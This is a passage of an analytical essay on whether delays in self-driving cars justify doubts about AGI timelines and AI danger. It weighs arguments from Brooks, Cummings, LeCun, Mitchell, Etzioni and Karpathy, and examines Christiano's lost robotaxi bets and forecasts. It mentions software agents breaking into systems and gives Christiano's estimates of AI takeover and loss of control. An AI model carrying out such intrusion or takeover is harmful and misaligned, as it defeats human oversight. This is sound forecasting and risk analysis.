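3. Chris Urmson, who had left Google and ran the self-driving company Aurora, expected driverless cars to join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", which means by 2049 to 2069.
4. AGI is therefore at least that far off, and probably much further.
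5. Nobody can yet say anything sensible about the threat from AGI, because people will have had to rebuild the world for other reasons long before it arrives.

Brooks put great weight on Urmson's word. Urmson was no "grumpy old professor", he wrote, and had every reason to be hopeful about cars.

This argument differs from the one other engineers make about last-mile friction because Brooks doesn't need to explain why cars are slow. When a reader took him to mean that cars were late because they needed AGI, he replied that he hadn't said that. He told another reader that, as a matter of logic, if A includes everything in B, and B will take 30 to 50 years, then A will take at least as long.

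Brooks's own date for AGI was much later than 2069. He answered 2200 when the writer Martin Ford surveyed 18 AI researchers for a book, and he later used 2300 in talks. When a reader asked how he had worked out 2300, he said he had chosen it to show "the absolute inanity of predicting dates for when we will understand intelligence". *AI has been delayed*, a sympathetic blog post, missed the joke and reported the date as a straightforward prediction. The joke also undermines the essay a little, because if nobody can put a date on AGI, Brooks can't know that it is centuries away.

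### What Urmson actually forecast

The phrase "30 to 50 years" is only part of Urmson's answer. In *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*, an April 2019 interview, The Verge asked him whether driverless cars were really going to happen. He expected small-scale deployments in the next five years, after which the cars would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". He gave the same forecast to Velodyne Lidar, a maker of sensors for such cars. In June he told Slate that Americans would see the cars in a handful of cities in five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* In Sequoia Capital's *MEET Chris* (December 2019), he expected the first few hundred or thousand within five years.

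One of Brooks's readers posted several such quotations in the comments under the essay, including one in which Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. Brooks replied, "You are mining words to find a story that is not in them." He took Urmson to mean that Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere a person could, was 30 to 50 years away. Brooks said the early services would run in limited areas and mostly in conditions where a car could stop if it couldn't handle a situation. He also said that tens of thousands of cars without safety drivers were "not going to happen" by 2020 or 2021.

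Brooks was right about 2021 and described the early services well, but the reader understood Urmson better. None of the quotations mentions Level 5, and "phase in" describes the spread of a technology that already works. By May 2024, five years after the interview, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week with several hundred cars, so Urmson's lower figure was about right and his higher figure was much too high. The word "everywhere" in Slate's report gives Brooks some support, because a car that works everywhere is close to Level 5, but it could also mean that the cars would be common.

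Brooks's argument depends on when a machine can first drive, which may be decades before such machines fill the roads. Americans own roughly 290 million cars and trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle drove itself from tomorrow, replacing the rest would take about 18 years. So a good part of Urmson's 30 to 50 years is probably the time needed to replace old cars, which doesn't limit how soon AI can learn to do something. If the small deployments count as the first ability to drive, the lower bound for dangerous AI moves to about 2024, which rules out almost no future dates.

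### How much the lower bound proves

If Brooks read Urmson correctly and Level 5 will take until at least 2049, then AGI can't come sooner, because Brooks defines AGI as including the ability to drive. One reader wondered whether an AGI would be able to drive at all, since driving seems more like reflex than reasoning. Brooks answered that a machine that can't do what people can be taught to do is not as general as a person, so it isn't an AGI.

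But the bound isn't enough to support Brooks's conclusion that the experts in Ford's book were "wildly optimistic". Their average date for AGI was 2099, 30 years after the end of Urmson's range. (Without Brooks's own answer of 2200, the other 17 averaged about 2093.) The bound does conflict with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029, and with the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI in five to ten years. To argue that AGI will arrive after 2099, Brooks relies on his belief that driving is "a very low bound", and the record of driverless cars doesn't show how low it is.

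If an AGI could drive, the chance of a Level 5 car by 2040 has to be at least as high as the chance of AGI by 2040. Brooks trusts the car forecast and lowers the AGI forecast to fit. Someone with separate reasons to give AGI a 20% chance by 2040 should instead raise the chance of a Level 5 car to at least 20%. Urmson was presumably thinking about sensors, factories and money when he answered, and nobody had asked him how AGI would affect cars if it came first.

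Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, turned Brooks's point into a question about evidence, which is a better way to use it. If AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, how likely is it that nobody would have built a Level 5 car by 2023? Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035. They think the chance of having no Level 5 car by 2023 is 60% if AGI is coming that soon and 95% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their new estimate should be:

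(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

The absence of Level 5 cars lowers their estimate from 30% to 21%. To end up below 5%, they would have to think that, if AGI were that close, there was less than about a 12% chance of reaching 2023 without a Level 5 car.

Bouchard lists several reasons why that chance might be fairly high. The one Bouchard finds most plausible is that a car has to carry its computer, while a language model can use a whole data centre. Another is that driving may be nearly as hard as AGI, in which case AGI might follow soon after the first Level 5 car.

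Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that 12 years is a long time in this field. Twelve years earlier, in December 2011, neural networks were a minor area of research and one with ten layers seemed enormous. He objected to people being confident that AGI would not arrive by 2035, but said he was not predicting that it would. Another commenter, Chris Leong, pointed out that anyone who has used a language model already knows it is unreliable, so someone who has allowed for that should be careful about lowering their estimate of AI's abilities again because self-driving cars were slow to arrive.

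### Danger without a driving licence

If AI systems short of AGI can do serious harm, the date of AGI is the wrong date to forecast. People who can't drive can still write computer viruses or run frauds. Similarly, a software-only agent, which acts through computers and networks and controls no robot or vehicle, can do harm without being able to drive. Such agents have already broken into computer systems.

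Brooks therefore needs another premise, that only a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities could be dangerous. He had offered one in November 2014 in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, where he wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need intentions of its own, a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of people, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools" to outdo them. Allowing "other tools" makes the last requirement much weaker than a need for hands, since a computer network is a tool and so is a person the AI has paid or deceived. The list also leaves out misuse, in which a person supplies the intention.

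A self-driving taxi has to get nearly every trip right, but an AI agent attacking a computer system needs to succeed only once. If the agent breaks in on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of getting in at least once. However, failed attempts warn the defenders. The comparison with cars works better for a catastrophe that takes a long series of steps, each of which must succeed without anyone noticing.

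The same gap weakens a longer and more quantitative argument from driving. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses cars to argue that getting AI to do things reliably is much harder than getting it to do them at all. It notes that Uber and Lyft had given up their self-driving programmes and that the value of self-driving start-ups had fallen 81% in two years. It adds that nobody was better placed to predict the outcome than the companies and their investors, who had spent about $100 billion.

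Investors in self-driving cars were too hopeful when they put their money in, and anyone who took the 2022 slump as a forecast would have missed Waymo's tenfold growth between 2024 and 2026. The paper also counts AI as "transformative AGI" only if it can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person costs. Even if the chance of that by 2043 really is below 1%, an AI that doesn't meet this definition, such as one that is superb with software but can't do physical work, might still be dangerous.

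### Missy Cummings and unreliable AI

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, knows the failures of driverless cars as well as anyone. She became senior safety adviser to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in late 2021. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in 2023, she drew five lessons:

- Human error moves from the driver to the programmer. In 2021 and 2022 faulty software sent a Pony.ai car into a sign and a TuSimple lorry into a concrete barrier.
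- Failures are hard to predict. Cars from several makers brake hard for no visible reason, and by May 2022 NHTSA had 758 complaints of this about two Tesla models.
- Estimating probabilities is not the same as judgment. In June 2022 a Cruise car turning left guessed that an oncoming car would turn too, stopped in the middle of the junction, and was hit.
- AI needs maintenance as the world changes. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had assumed the dimensions of an ordinary one, and had rejected laser data that showed where the bus really was.
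- AI affects the system around it. One driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote staff.

Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides, applies the same lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

Later events have supported some of her claims. She named construction zones among the things that cars' software would need constant updates to handle, three years before Waymo's cars drove into them. The San Francisco power cut stranded cars much as in her example of the 20 Cruises, but on a much larger scale. Her claim that self-driving cars have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions has held up less well, at least for Waymo, as Kusano and colleagues found no such excess in their crash study.

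Cummings wants regulators to set limits on AI now and to hire people who understand it. But she calls it "irresponsible" to ask for a ban or even a pause, and complains that "Chicken Littles" who think machines can already outsmart people have too much influence on the debate. She and Brooks look at much the same failures and both doubt that powerful AI is close, but she sees those failures as an urgent reason to act.

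Her two positions are compatible, because an unintelligent machine can still be dangerous when it controls a two-tonne car. Her reasons for the second are weaker, though. She wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast was fair when language models mostly answered questions, but it is less fair once people let them operate computers. Many people also fear powerful AI partly because its makers can't predict how it will fail, a point she makes herself in her second lesson.

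### LeCun, Mitchell and Etzioni

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, regularly uses cars and dishwashers as examples in his talks. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) observed that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any ten-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher in minutes. He said machines could do neither, and by driving he meant unlimited Level 5 driving. He took this, along with Moravec's paradox, to show that AI was "missing something really big". In a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he contrasted the same failures with language models' success at the bar exam (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*).

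By February 2026 the comparison had narrowed. LeCun told a summit in India that there were no self-driving cars "that can teach themselves to drive in 20 hours of practice" (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). This complaint is about how the car learns, so no amount of success by Waymo would refute it. Twenty hours at 30 miles per hour is 600 miles, and Waymo has driven more than 200 million. LeCun is right that this is a very inefficient way to learn. But a company can train its software once and copy it to every car, whereas every teenager learning to drive starts from nothing. Inefficient learning makes an ability expensive to develop, but no less useful or dangerous once developed.

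LeCun's reasons for not fearing AI are mostly separate from this argument. He expects machines to surpass people in every domain eventually, and says in the Harvard slides that "we should welcome that not fear it". He thinks engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says that getting it slightly wrong "may hurt some people" but will not wipe out humanity. This assumes that the early failures will be small enough to learn from, which his opponents dispute. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), he still called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were making some high-school students depressed.

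Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opened her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* with the self-driving cars that had failed to appear in 2020. She also quoted a 1984 warning from the AI researcher Drew McDermott that funding might collapse if autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". An AI winter began about five years after his warning.

Mitchell's case against AI danger comes much later in the paper and has little to do with cars. She calls predictions about the risks from superintelligent machines "lurid" and blames them on the idea that intelligence can exist apart from a body, emotions and common sense. In a famous thought experiment, a brilliant machine turns the Earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make them. Mitchell doubts that anything so clever could have so little common sense. In June 2023, she and LeCun argued in a public debate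 in Toronto that AI is not an existential threat.

Her paper inadvertently provides some evidence about how far to generalise from cars. It names three long-promised technologies that had proved harder than expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. ChatGPT came out about a year and a half later, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to such programs. Driverless taxis have reached 15 American cities. Housekeeping robots have still not arrived. The delay in one technology turned out to be a poor guide to when the others would arrive, although in 2021 all three looked like examples of one problem.

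Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, gave cars a more precise job. In a February 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full with a critic's comments, he proposed four "canaries" whose collapse would warn people that human-level AI was coming:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems,
- self-driving cars at a human level,
- AI doctors that can do most of a doctor's job,
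- programs that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Since all four were healthy, he thought worrying about superintelligence was a distraction. If one collapsed, he expected there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

Etzioni deserves credit for saying in advance what would change his mind. Of his "canaries", or warning signs, the one for conversation has plainly appeared since then. The one for driving has at least partly appeared, as Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than people where they operate, though they don't operate everywhere. The critic had already pointed out in 2020 that if the warning signs appear only when human-level AI is near, they can't also guarantee plenty of time to prepare. The critic compared waiting for them to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation until an epidemic has started.

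### Did the cars come first?

If these experts came to doubt AI danger because of what happened with cars, their agreement is some evidence of how strongly that experience supports the doubt. If they already held the view and later used cars as an example, outsiders should judge the driving record for themselves and not count the experts' agreement as extra evidence. The experts are also not entirely independent of each other, since Mitchell quotes Brooks in her paper and thanks him for comments on a draft.

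Brooks held his view before any of the famous self-driving car deadlines had passed. In November 2014, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". His examples were the Roomba, which doesn't know that people exist, and Baxter, his company's factory robot. He also pointed out that people had been building winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird. He later made the same argument using self-driving cars instead of the bird comparison.

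A few months later, Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". This time his examples were chess programs and image recognition. He argued that when people see a machine label a photograph of a baby, they assume it knows what a person who could label the photograph would know. He told Martin Ford that AI had nothing "anywhere near as good as an insect", so superintelligence didn't frighten him.

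The broken promises of Musk and the carmakers can't have formed Brooks's opinion, but the long wait for driverless cars before them might have. In the comments on his 2019 essay, Brooks says he was in the audience in 1987 when Ernst Dickmanns reported his van's motorway drive, and that he had followed every development since. By 2014 he had followed the field for 27 years, and driverless cars still hadn't arrived.

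Etzioni's order is similar. He published an article denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat in 2016, more than three years before his canaries. According to a reply, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he rested his case on a survey of AI researchers. He took up the subject again in October 2017 in a lecture, Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*

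Andrej Karpathy is the clearest example of someone whose views did come from self-driving cars. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was "definitely where I get a lot of my intuitions". In about 2014 a friend at Google's project had given him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He now says he is "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations of anything.

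Karpathy calls the progress that follows a demonstration a "march of nines", in which each step, such as from 90% reliability to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that rate, each nine takes about 20 to 30 months, and a system that works 90% of the time would need another seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. He expects AI to spread gradually through the economy for this reason.

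Karpathy applies the idea to software too, at least where mistakes can do serious harm. This is a larger step than he acknowledges, because programs are far quicker to test than cars, so a nine may take much less time in software than on the road. His reason for caution also makes it harder to use cars to play down AI risk. A bad mistake by a car injures people nearby, he told Patel, but in software "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be".

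## Paul Christiano's lost bets on robotaxis

Paul Christiano learned caution by betting on driverless cars, though a milder version than Karpathy learned by building self-driving software. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He led that work at OpenAI, later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now runs the non-profit he founded, the Alignment Research Center. Unlike most people who forecast driverless cars, he gave probabilities and bet on them. After he lost, he published an account of what he had got wrong.

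### A dozen bets on one event

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. Some of these were stricter and required the cars to be able to handle more than half of the commutes in each city. The bettors would calculate this by multiplying the share of days when the weather let the cars run by the share of commuters' starting points and destinations inside the service area.

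Christiano put the probability at 60% in April 2016. He put it at 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018, so he would no longer have taken his own side of the bet.

Someone with a 60% chance of winning expects to gain 20p for every £1 staked at even odds. Christiano knew this was a small advantage, but he wanted to take a position and test the general idea that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that today's limitations will last. Making a dozen bets did not spread his risk because they all depended on the same event, and by his own estimate he had a 40% chance of losing every one.

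Christiano lost the bets by a wide margin. In July 2023 he thought only Phoenix might meet the bar, and only since 2022. Waymo and Cruise both had waiting lists in San Francisco, where one Cruise user said the company carried many people only between 10pm and 5am, in half of the city. Readers counted eight places where Cruise had cars, plans or job adverts, so Christiano would have lost even on the most generous count.

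Christiano later thought he should have put the probability at 30 to 40%, given the evidence he had in 2016 and only 10 to 20 hours of research. He would still have been more optimistic than most people he asked, but he would have lost fewer bets and had better odds on the ones he lost.

### Who was too optimistic?

Christiano remembers that almost everyone he consulted thought 50% was too high, and that the three people who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. His recollection conflicts with the premise of the engineers' argument, that informed people expected driverless cars too soon. He thinks the field's reputation for wild optimism comes from company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk.

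He is right that a high valuation is weak evidence of optimism. General Motors paid $581 million for Cruise in 2016 (Efrati 2018, *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride*), and investors later valued it at about $30 billion. A buyer who thought success would be worth that much needed only a 2% chance of it to justify the purchase price. Justifying the more than $10 billion that General Motors eventually spent would take a chance of about one in three, but the company could stop spending at any point.

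Efrati also provides some independent support for Christiano's memory. In 2018, when companies were still promising driverless cars within a few years, a person with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology thought wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. That forecast, about 2028, still looks reasonable.

There are good reasons to discount Christiano's account somewhat. Some of the conversations were seven years old when he described them, and three specialists is a tiny sample. The people who took his bets were bound to be sceptics, because anyone who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him. He also puts too much of the blame on Musk. Ford, Lyft, the US Secretary of Transportation and Chris Urmson at Google all named dates and missed them, and Urmson was as well informed as anyone.

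But a company can announce a target date of 2021 while its engineers privately doubt it, and Efrati's source suggests that something like this happened at Cruise. The first premise therefore holds only in the weaker form that people who announced dates were too optimistic. Specialists with nothing to announce seem mostly to have been cautious.

In a 2026 comment, Christiano judged that driverless cars had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016. But he put the outcome at around his own 20th percentile, which presumably means he had thought faster progress was about 80% likely.

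### What Christiano learned

Christiano's main lesson is that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He thinks it is much bigger than anyone would guess from performance on academic benchmarks, and he expects to see it throughout machine learning. He had made similar mistakes about other kinds of AI before he worked in the field. But he doesn't think anyone can infer from self-driving cars how long the gap will take to close for a different technology.

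Christiano also decided to trust sceptical priors more, which means starting from the assumption that an impressive technology will take longer than it seems. Specialists know of many obstacles that they can't easily put into words, so their doubts deserve weight even when their arguments seem weak. He calls this a small change because someone who gives an event a 60% chance already expects to be wrong four times in ten.

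Christiano rejects the idea that reliability will hold back AI everywhere as it held back cars. Driving is unusual even among human jobs because most of it is easy and the driver's main task is to avoid a mistake in rare dangerous moments. Programmers, by contrast, can usually test their work before anyone relies on it. He also doubts that driving is an easy task that AI should master long before software engineering. Given Moravec's paradox, he thinks driving could be as hard for a machine as being a scientist.

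One reader of his post quantified Bouchard's point that a car has to carry its own computer, estimating that Tesla's self-driving chip used 36 watts. Over ten hours of driving, that comes to 0.36 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A system using ten times as much power would take about 6% of the car's range, and one using 100 times as much would take nearly two-thirds. These figures are rough, and chips are becoming more efficient, which lets a car carry more computing power.

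### How much one miss should count

Suppose three people had forecast the ten cities in April 2016. The event didn't happen in time, so each person's Brier score (lower is better) is simply the square of the probability they gave:

- 60%: 0.36
- 30%: 0.09
- 10%: 0.01

Christiano's 60% scored worse than a guess of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. But on a single event, the most extreme forecast on the correct side always gets the best Brier score. Someone who gave ten cities no chance would have scored perfectly, even though such certainty was unjustified.

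A likelihood ratio is more useful here because it compares how strongly two forecasters expected what actually happened. The 30% forecaster gave a 70% chance that the cities would not get robotaxis in time, and the 60% forecaster gave a 40% chance, so the ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the more cautious one by 1.75 to 1, or 64% to 36%, though the other could still easily be the better forecaster.

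The result favours the 10% forecaster over the 30% forecaster by a ratio of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so it barely distinguishes a strong sceptic from a moderate one. Losing the bets therefore doesn't refute Christiano's claim that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

The dozen lost bets amount to one observation, because they all concerned the same technology, the same companies and the same deadline. If they had been about twelve independent events, the ratio would be 1.75 to the power of 12, or about 825 to 1, which would be reason enough to stop listening to the 60% forecaster. The people who won don't learn much about their own judgment either, since an even-odds bet pays the same to someone who thought the chance was 45% as to someone who thought it was 1%.

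### The follow-up forecast

After Christiano published his account in July 2023, he said in reply to a reader that he would take the same bet at even odds with a deadline of July 2028. His median forecast was that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities in 2.5 years, or about January 2026. With the stricter rule about commutes, his median was 3.5 years, or January 2027. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years but changed both within a minute, and he told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable the forecasts were.

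On 24 February 2026, Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought its total to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nine of them counted towards Christiano's forecast, since Orlando is only about the 60th largest city in the country. Nashville became the tenth to count in April. That same month, a flood swept away an empty Waymo in San Antonio, and the company stopped carrying passengers there until September, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

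Waymo at first admitted riders in the new cities by invitation. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article from late April, lists only six cities where anyone with a smartphone could hail a robotaxi. On 25 June, Nashville became the seventh of the 50 largest cities to open to anyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo began inviting riders in three more cities on 1 September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

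The table follows Waymo's progress through the 50 largest cities in 2026, ignoring short pauses and counting one city for each service area.

| Date | Change | Cities with any public rides | Cities open to anyone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Dallas, Houston and San Antonio start by invitation | 9 | 5 | Waymo |
| 7 April | Nashville starts by invitation | 10 | 5 | Waymo |
| 15 April | Miami opens to everyone | 10 | 6 | Waymo |
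| Later in April | San Antonio stops | 9 | 6 | CultureMap San Antonio |
| 25 June | Nashville opens to everyone | 9 | 7 | Waymo |
| 4 August | Dallas opens to everyone | 9 | 8 | Waymo |
| 20 August | Houston opens to everyone | 9 | 9 | Waymo |
| 1 September | Denver, San Diego and Tampa start by invitation | 12 | 9 | CleanTechnica |
| 14 October | San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa open to everyone | At least 13 | 12 | Waymo |

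The forecast came true in April, about three months after Christiano's median, if invitations count, or on 14 October, about nine months after, if a service has to be open to anyone. Christiano seems to prefer the second reading. In his 2026 comment he noted that a few cities probably still had waiting lists, and guessed that he would reach the threshold a bit before three years had passed, but it took slightly more than three.

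The dates also depend on what counts as a separate city. Waymo's Bay Area service already included San José, the 12th or 13th largest city in the country (KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*). Counting it separately moves the two dates to 24 February and 20 August. A strict judge might leave out Atlanta and Austin, where people can book a Waymo only through Uber (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*). Even without them, the total reached ten on 14 October.

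An event is as likely to happen after a median forecast as before it, so a result nine months late is unremarkable. Christiano was too optimistic again, but by much less. The original bets did not require large cities, so Orlando would have counted. Their basic terms would have been met by 20 August 2026, about three years late. He would already have won the even-odds bet for July 2028.

His forecast for the stricter rule will probably miss by more. In 2026 he expected it to come true a bit early, before January 2027. But Waymo's service area in Houston was about 25 square miles at launch (Axios, *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston*, 2026), or about 4% of the city's land. In Nashville it was about 60 square miles (Waymo, 2026), roughly an eighth of the city.

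Jobs cluster in city centres, so service areas there contain a larger share of commuters' workplaces than of the land. But a car can complete a commute only if both the home and the workplace are inside the area. If 40% of homes and 40% of workplaces were inside, and people chose where to live without regard to where they worked, the cars could serve only 16% of commutes. To serve half, the area would have to contain about 71% of each. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas in late October, but its Las Vegas service still covered just 24 square miles (Waymo). It looks very unlikely that ten cities will reach half by January.

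### From robotaxis to transformative AI

In the same July 2023 post, Christiano gave about a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He thought he should have given robotaxis about the same probability, but he saw two big differences between the forecasts. He had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI, and the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low, whereas the people he knew in self-driving had thought it was too high for their technology.

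The first difference is not very reassuring because, as one reader pointed out, spending more hours on a problem doesn't correct a biased way of thinking about it. The second matters more, although people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and Christiano chose which researchers to respect. If his lost bets teach us to listen to specialists, they give little support to engineers from other fields who think AI specialists expect AGI too soon.

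Experience with self-driving cars doesn't always make people expect slow progress in AI. A reader who had worked on self-driving software for several years told Christiano that he was "badly wrong, again", this time for being too cautious. The reader gave a 90% chance that AI's growth would sustain itself by July 2033, for example by bringing in more money than it cost.

Christiano has since moved a long way in that direction. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI might become able to do all of AI research in several months to several years. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

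He next gave figures in *Paul Christiano*, a November interview with Patel (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, at about one in three within a year if development did not slow down. He said the risk of an AI takeover in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This isn't necessarily an increase on 4%, which is proportionally closer to 10% (a factor of 2.5) than to 1% (a factor of 4).

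A 30% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 3.5% a year. A one-in-three chance within a single year is more than nine times as high, and it is for a more powerful kind of AI. He said he was more concerned because of the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. That month he told an audience in Toronto that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they are able to slow down later (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

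The likelihood ratio of 1.75 gives a rough idea of how far to discount Christiano's new forecast because of the lost bets. Suppose someone thinks his probabilities are equally likely to be about right or twice as high as they should be, as 60% would be if the correct probability were 30%. Before taking the lost bets into account, they would average one-third and one-sixth and give superintelligence within a year a 25% chance. The lost bets reduce the weight on his probabilities being about right to 36% and raise the weight on their being twice too high to 64%, which lowers the estimate to about 23%.

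## Forecasting panels on robotaxis and on mathematics

Christiano's dozen bets show how one person judged one event. Forecasting tournaments offer broader evidence because hundreds of people answer the same questions, and few of them have a product to sell. Two such projects have covered driverless cars. One, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also asked its members about mathematics, so their forecasts about cars can be compared with those about a task that AI does entirely in software.

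### A tournament in 2017 and 2018

The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania ran a public forecasting tournament about the car industry from July 2017 to August 2018 with Good Judgment, a company that applies the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight of them about autonomous vehicles. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, found that forecasters were initially optimistic on six of those eight questions, and that the actual outcome went against progress on five.

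Those totals mix very different things. Two of the three results in favour of progress were a legal settlement between Waymo and Uber and the number of times developers had copied Baidu's driving software, neither of which shows that a car can drive. One of the five results against progress was that California received 26 reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles in half a year, but more accidents can also mean more cars on the road. Another was that the president had not signed a law exempting more driverless cars from safety standards.

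Only four of the questions were about companies getting cars or permits:

| Event | Crowd's early forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo opens a driverless service to the public before July 2018 | About 75% | Yes, under a lenient rule |
| General Motors tests an autonomous car in New York City before April 2018 | About 70% | No |
| At least one company holds a California permit for driverless testing on 1 July 2018 | About 85% | No |
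| Audi sells or leases a car with Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system, before 20 July 2018 | Near 0% | No |

The crowd's early probabilities for the four events add up to about 2.3, so it expected about two of them to happen, and at most one did. Optimism about driverless cars in 2017 was therefore shared by people who were not selling cars, as well as by the executives who announced dates.

The crowd also corrected itself quickly. Its forecast for the New York test fell from 70% to about 35% in the first half of January 2018 and then drifted towards zero. On 18 March an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and most of the forecasters who still expected the New York test to happen changed their minds. On 15 of the 17 questions, the crowd either started on the right side or moved to it before the deadline. But the deadlines were only months away, and correcting a forecast as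 a deadline approaches is much easier than judging in 2017 what cars will do in 2025.

### Waymo's "public" service

The crowd's worst forecast on driverless cars was on the Waymo question. It began at about 75% in November 2017, soon after Waymo announced that it was testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The forecast had dropped to 15% by early 2018 and stayed there until 13 March, when the organisers ruled that the event had happened.

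Their ruling was generous. They had said in advance that Waymo's Early Rider programme would count, although Waymo had picked its volunteer members, and that a safety operator could be in the car outside the driver's seat. Waymo first opened a service that was public and driverless in the everyday sense in October 2020, more than two years after the deadline.

The crowd's final 15% gets a Brier score (lower is better) of (0.15 − 1)² ≈ 0.72 under the organisers' ruling and (0.15 − 0)² ≈ 0.02 under the everyday meaning. The organisers scored the question fairly, since their rule was public from the start. But the 0.02 is better evidence of how well people judged the technology, because the doubters cited legal liability and public mistrust, which suggests that many of them were thinking of a real commercial launch.

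The crowd stayed wrong to the end on only one other question, about how many Model 3 cars Tesla would deliver. Most people relied on a Bloomberg tracker that estimated production, and they expected at least 36,000 deliveries. Tesla delivered 28,394. In both cases the crowd seems to have misread the question at least as much as it misjudged the industry.

### The share of robotaxi trips in 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

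In the opening survey, the researchers asked what percentage of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. They gave a starting figure of 0.27%, calculated by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by the industry's 13.6 million daily trips.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the paper, explained his own answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started by checking the definitions and the arithmetic behind the 0.27%. Then he looked at how other technologies had spread, usually slowly, then fast, then slowly again as they ran out of new users. He judged that robotaxis were near the start of the fast part. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that the total was doubling every year, so he carried the doubling forward from 2024:

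- 2027: 0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%
- 2030: 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

Mayland then did a "pre-mortem", imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He thought his figures might be too low if regulators were relaxed and Musk managed to turn existing Teslas into robotaxis all at once, or too high if an accident caused a backlash. A single year without growth would cut his 2030 figure to 8.6%, close to the median superforecaster's 8%.

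His starting date is slightly too early. The institute dated the 0.27% to the last quarter of 2024 but based it on a Waymo figure from April 2025. Starting the same doubling in April 2025 gives about 1.7% at the end of 2027 and 13.5% at the end of 2030.

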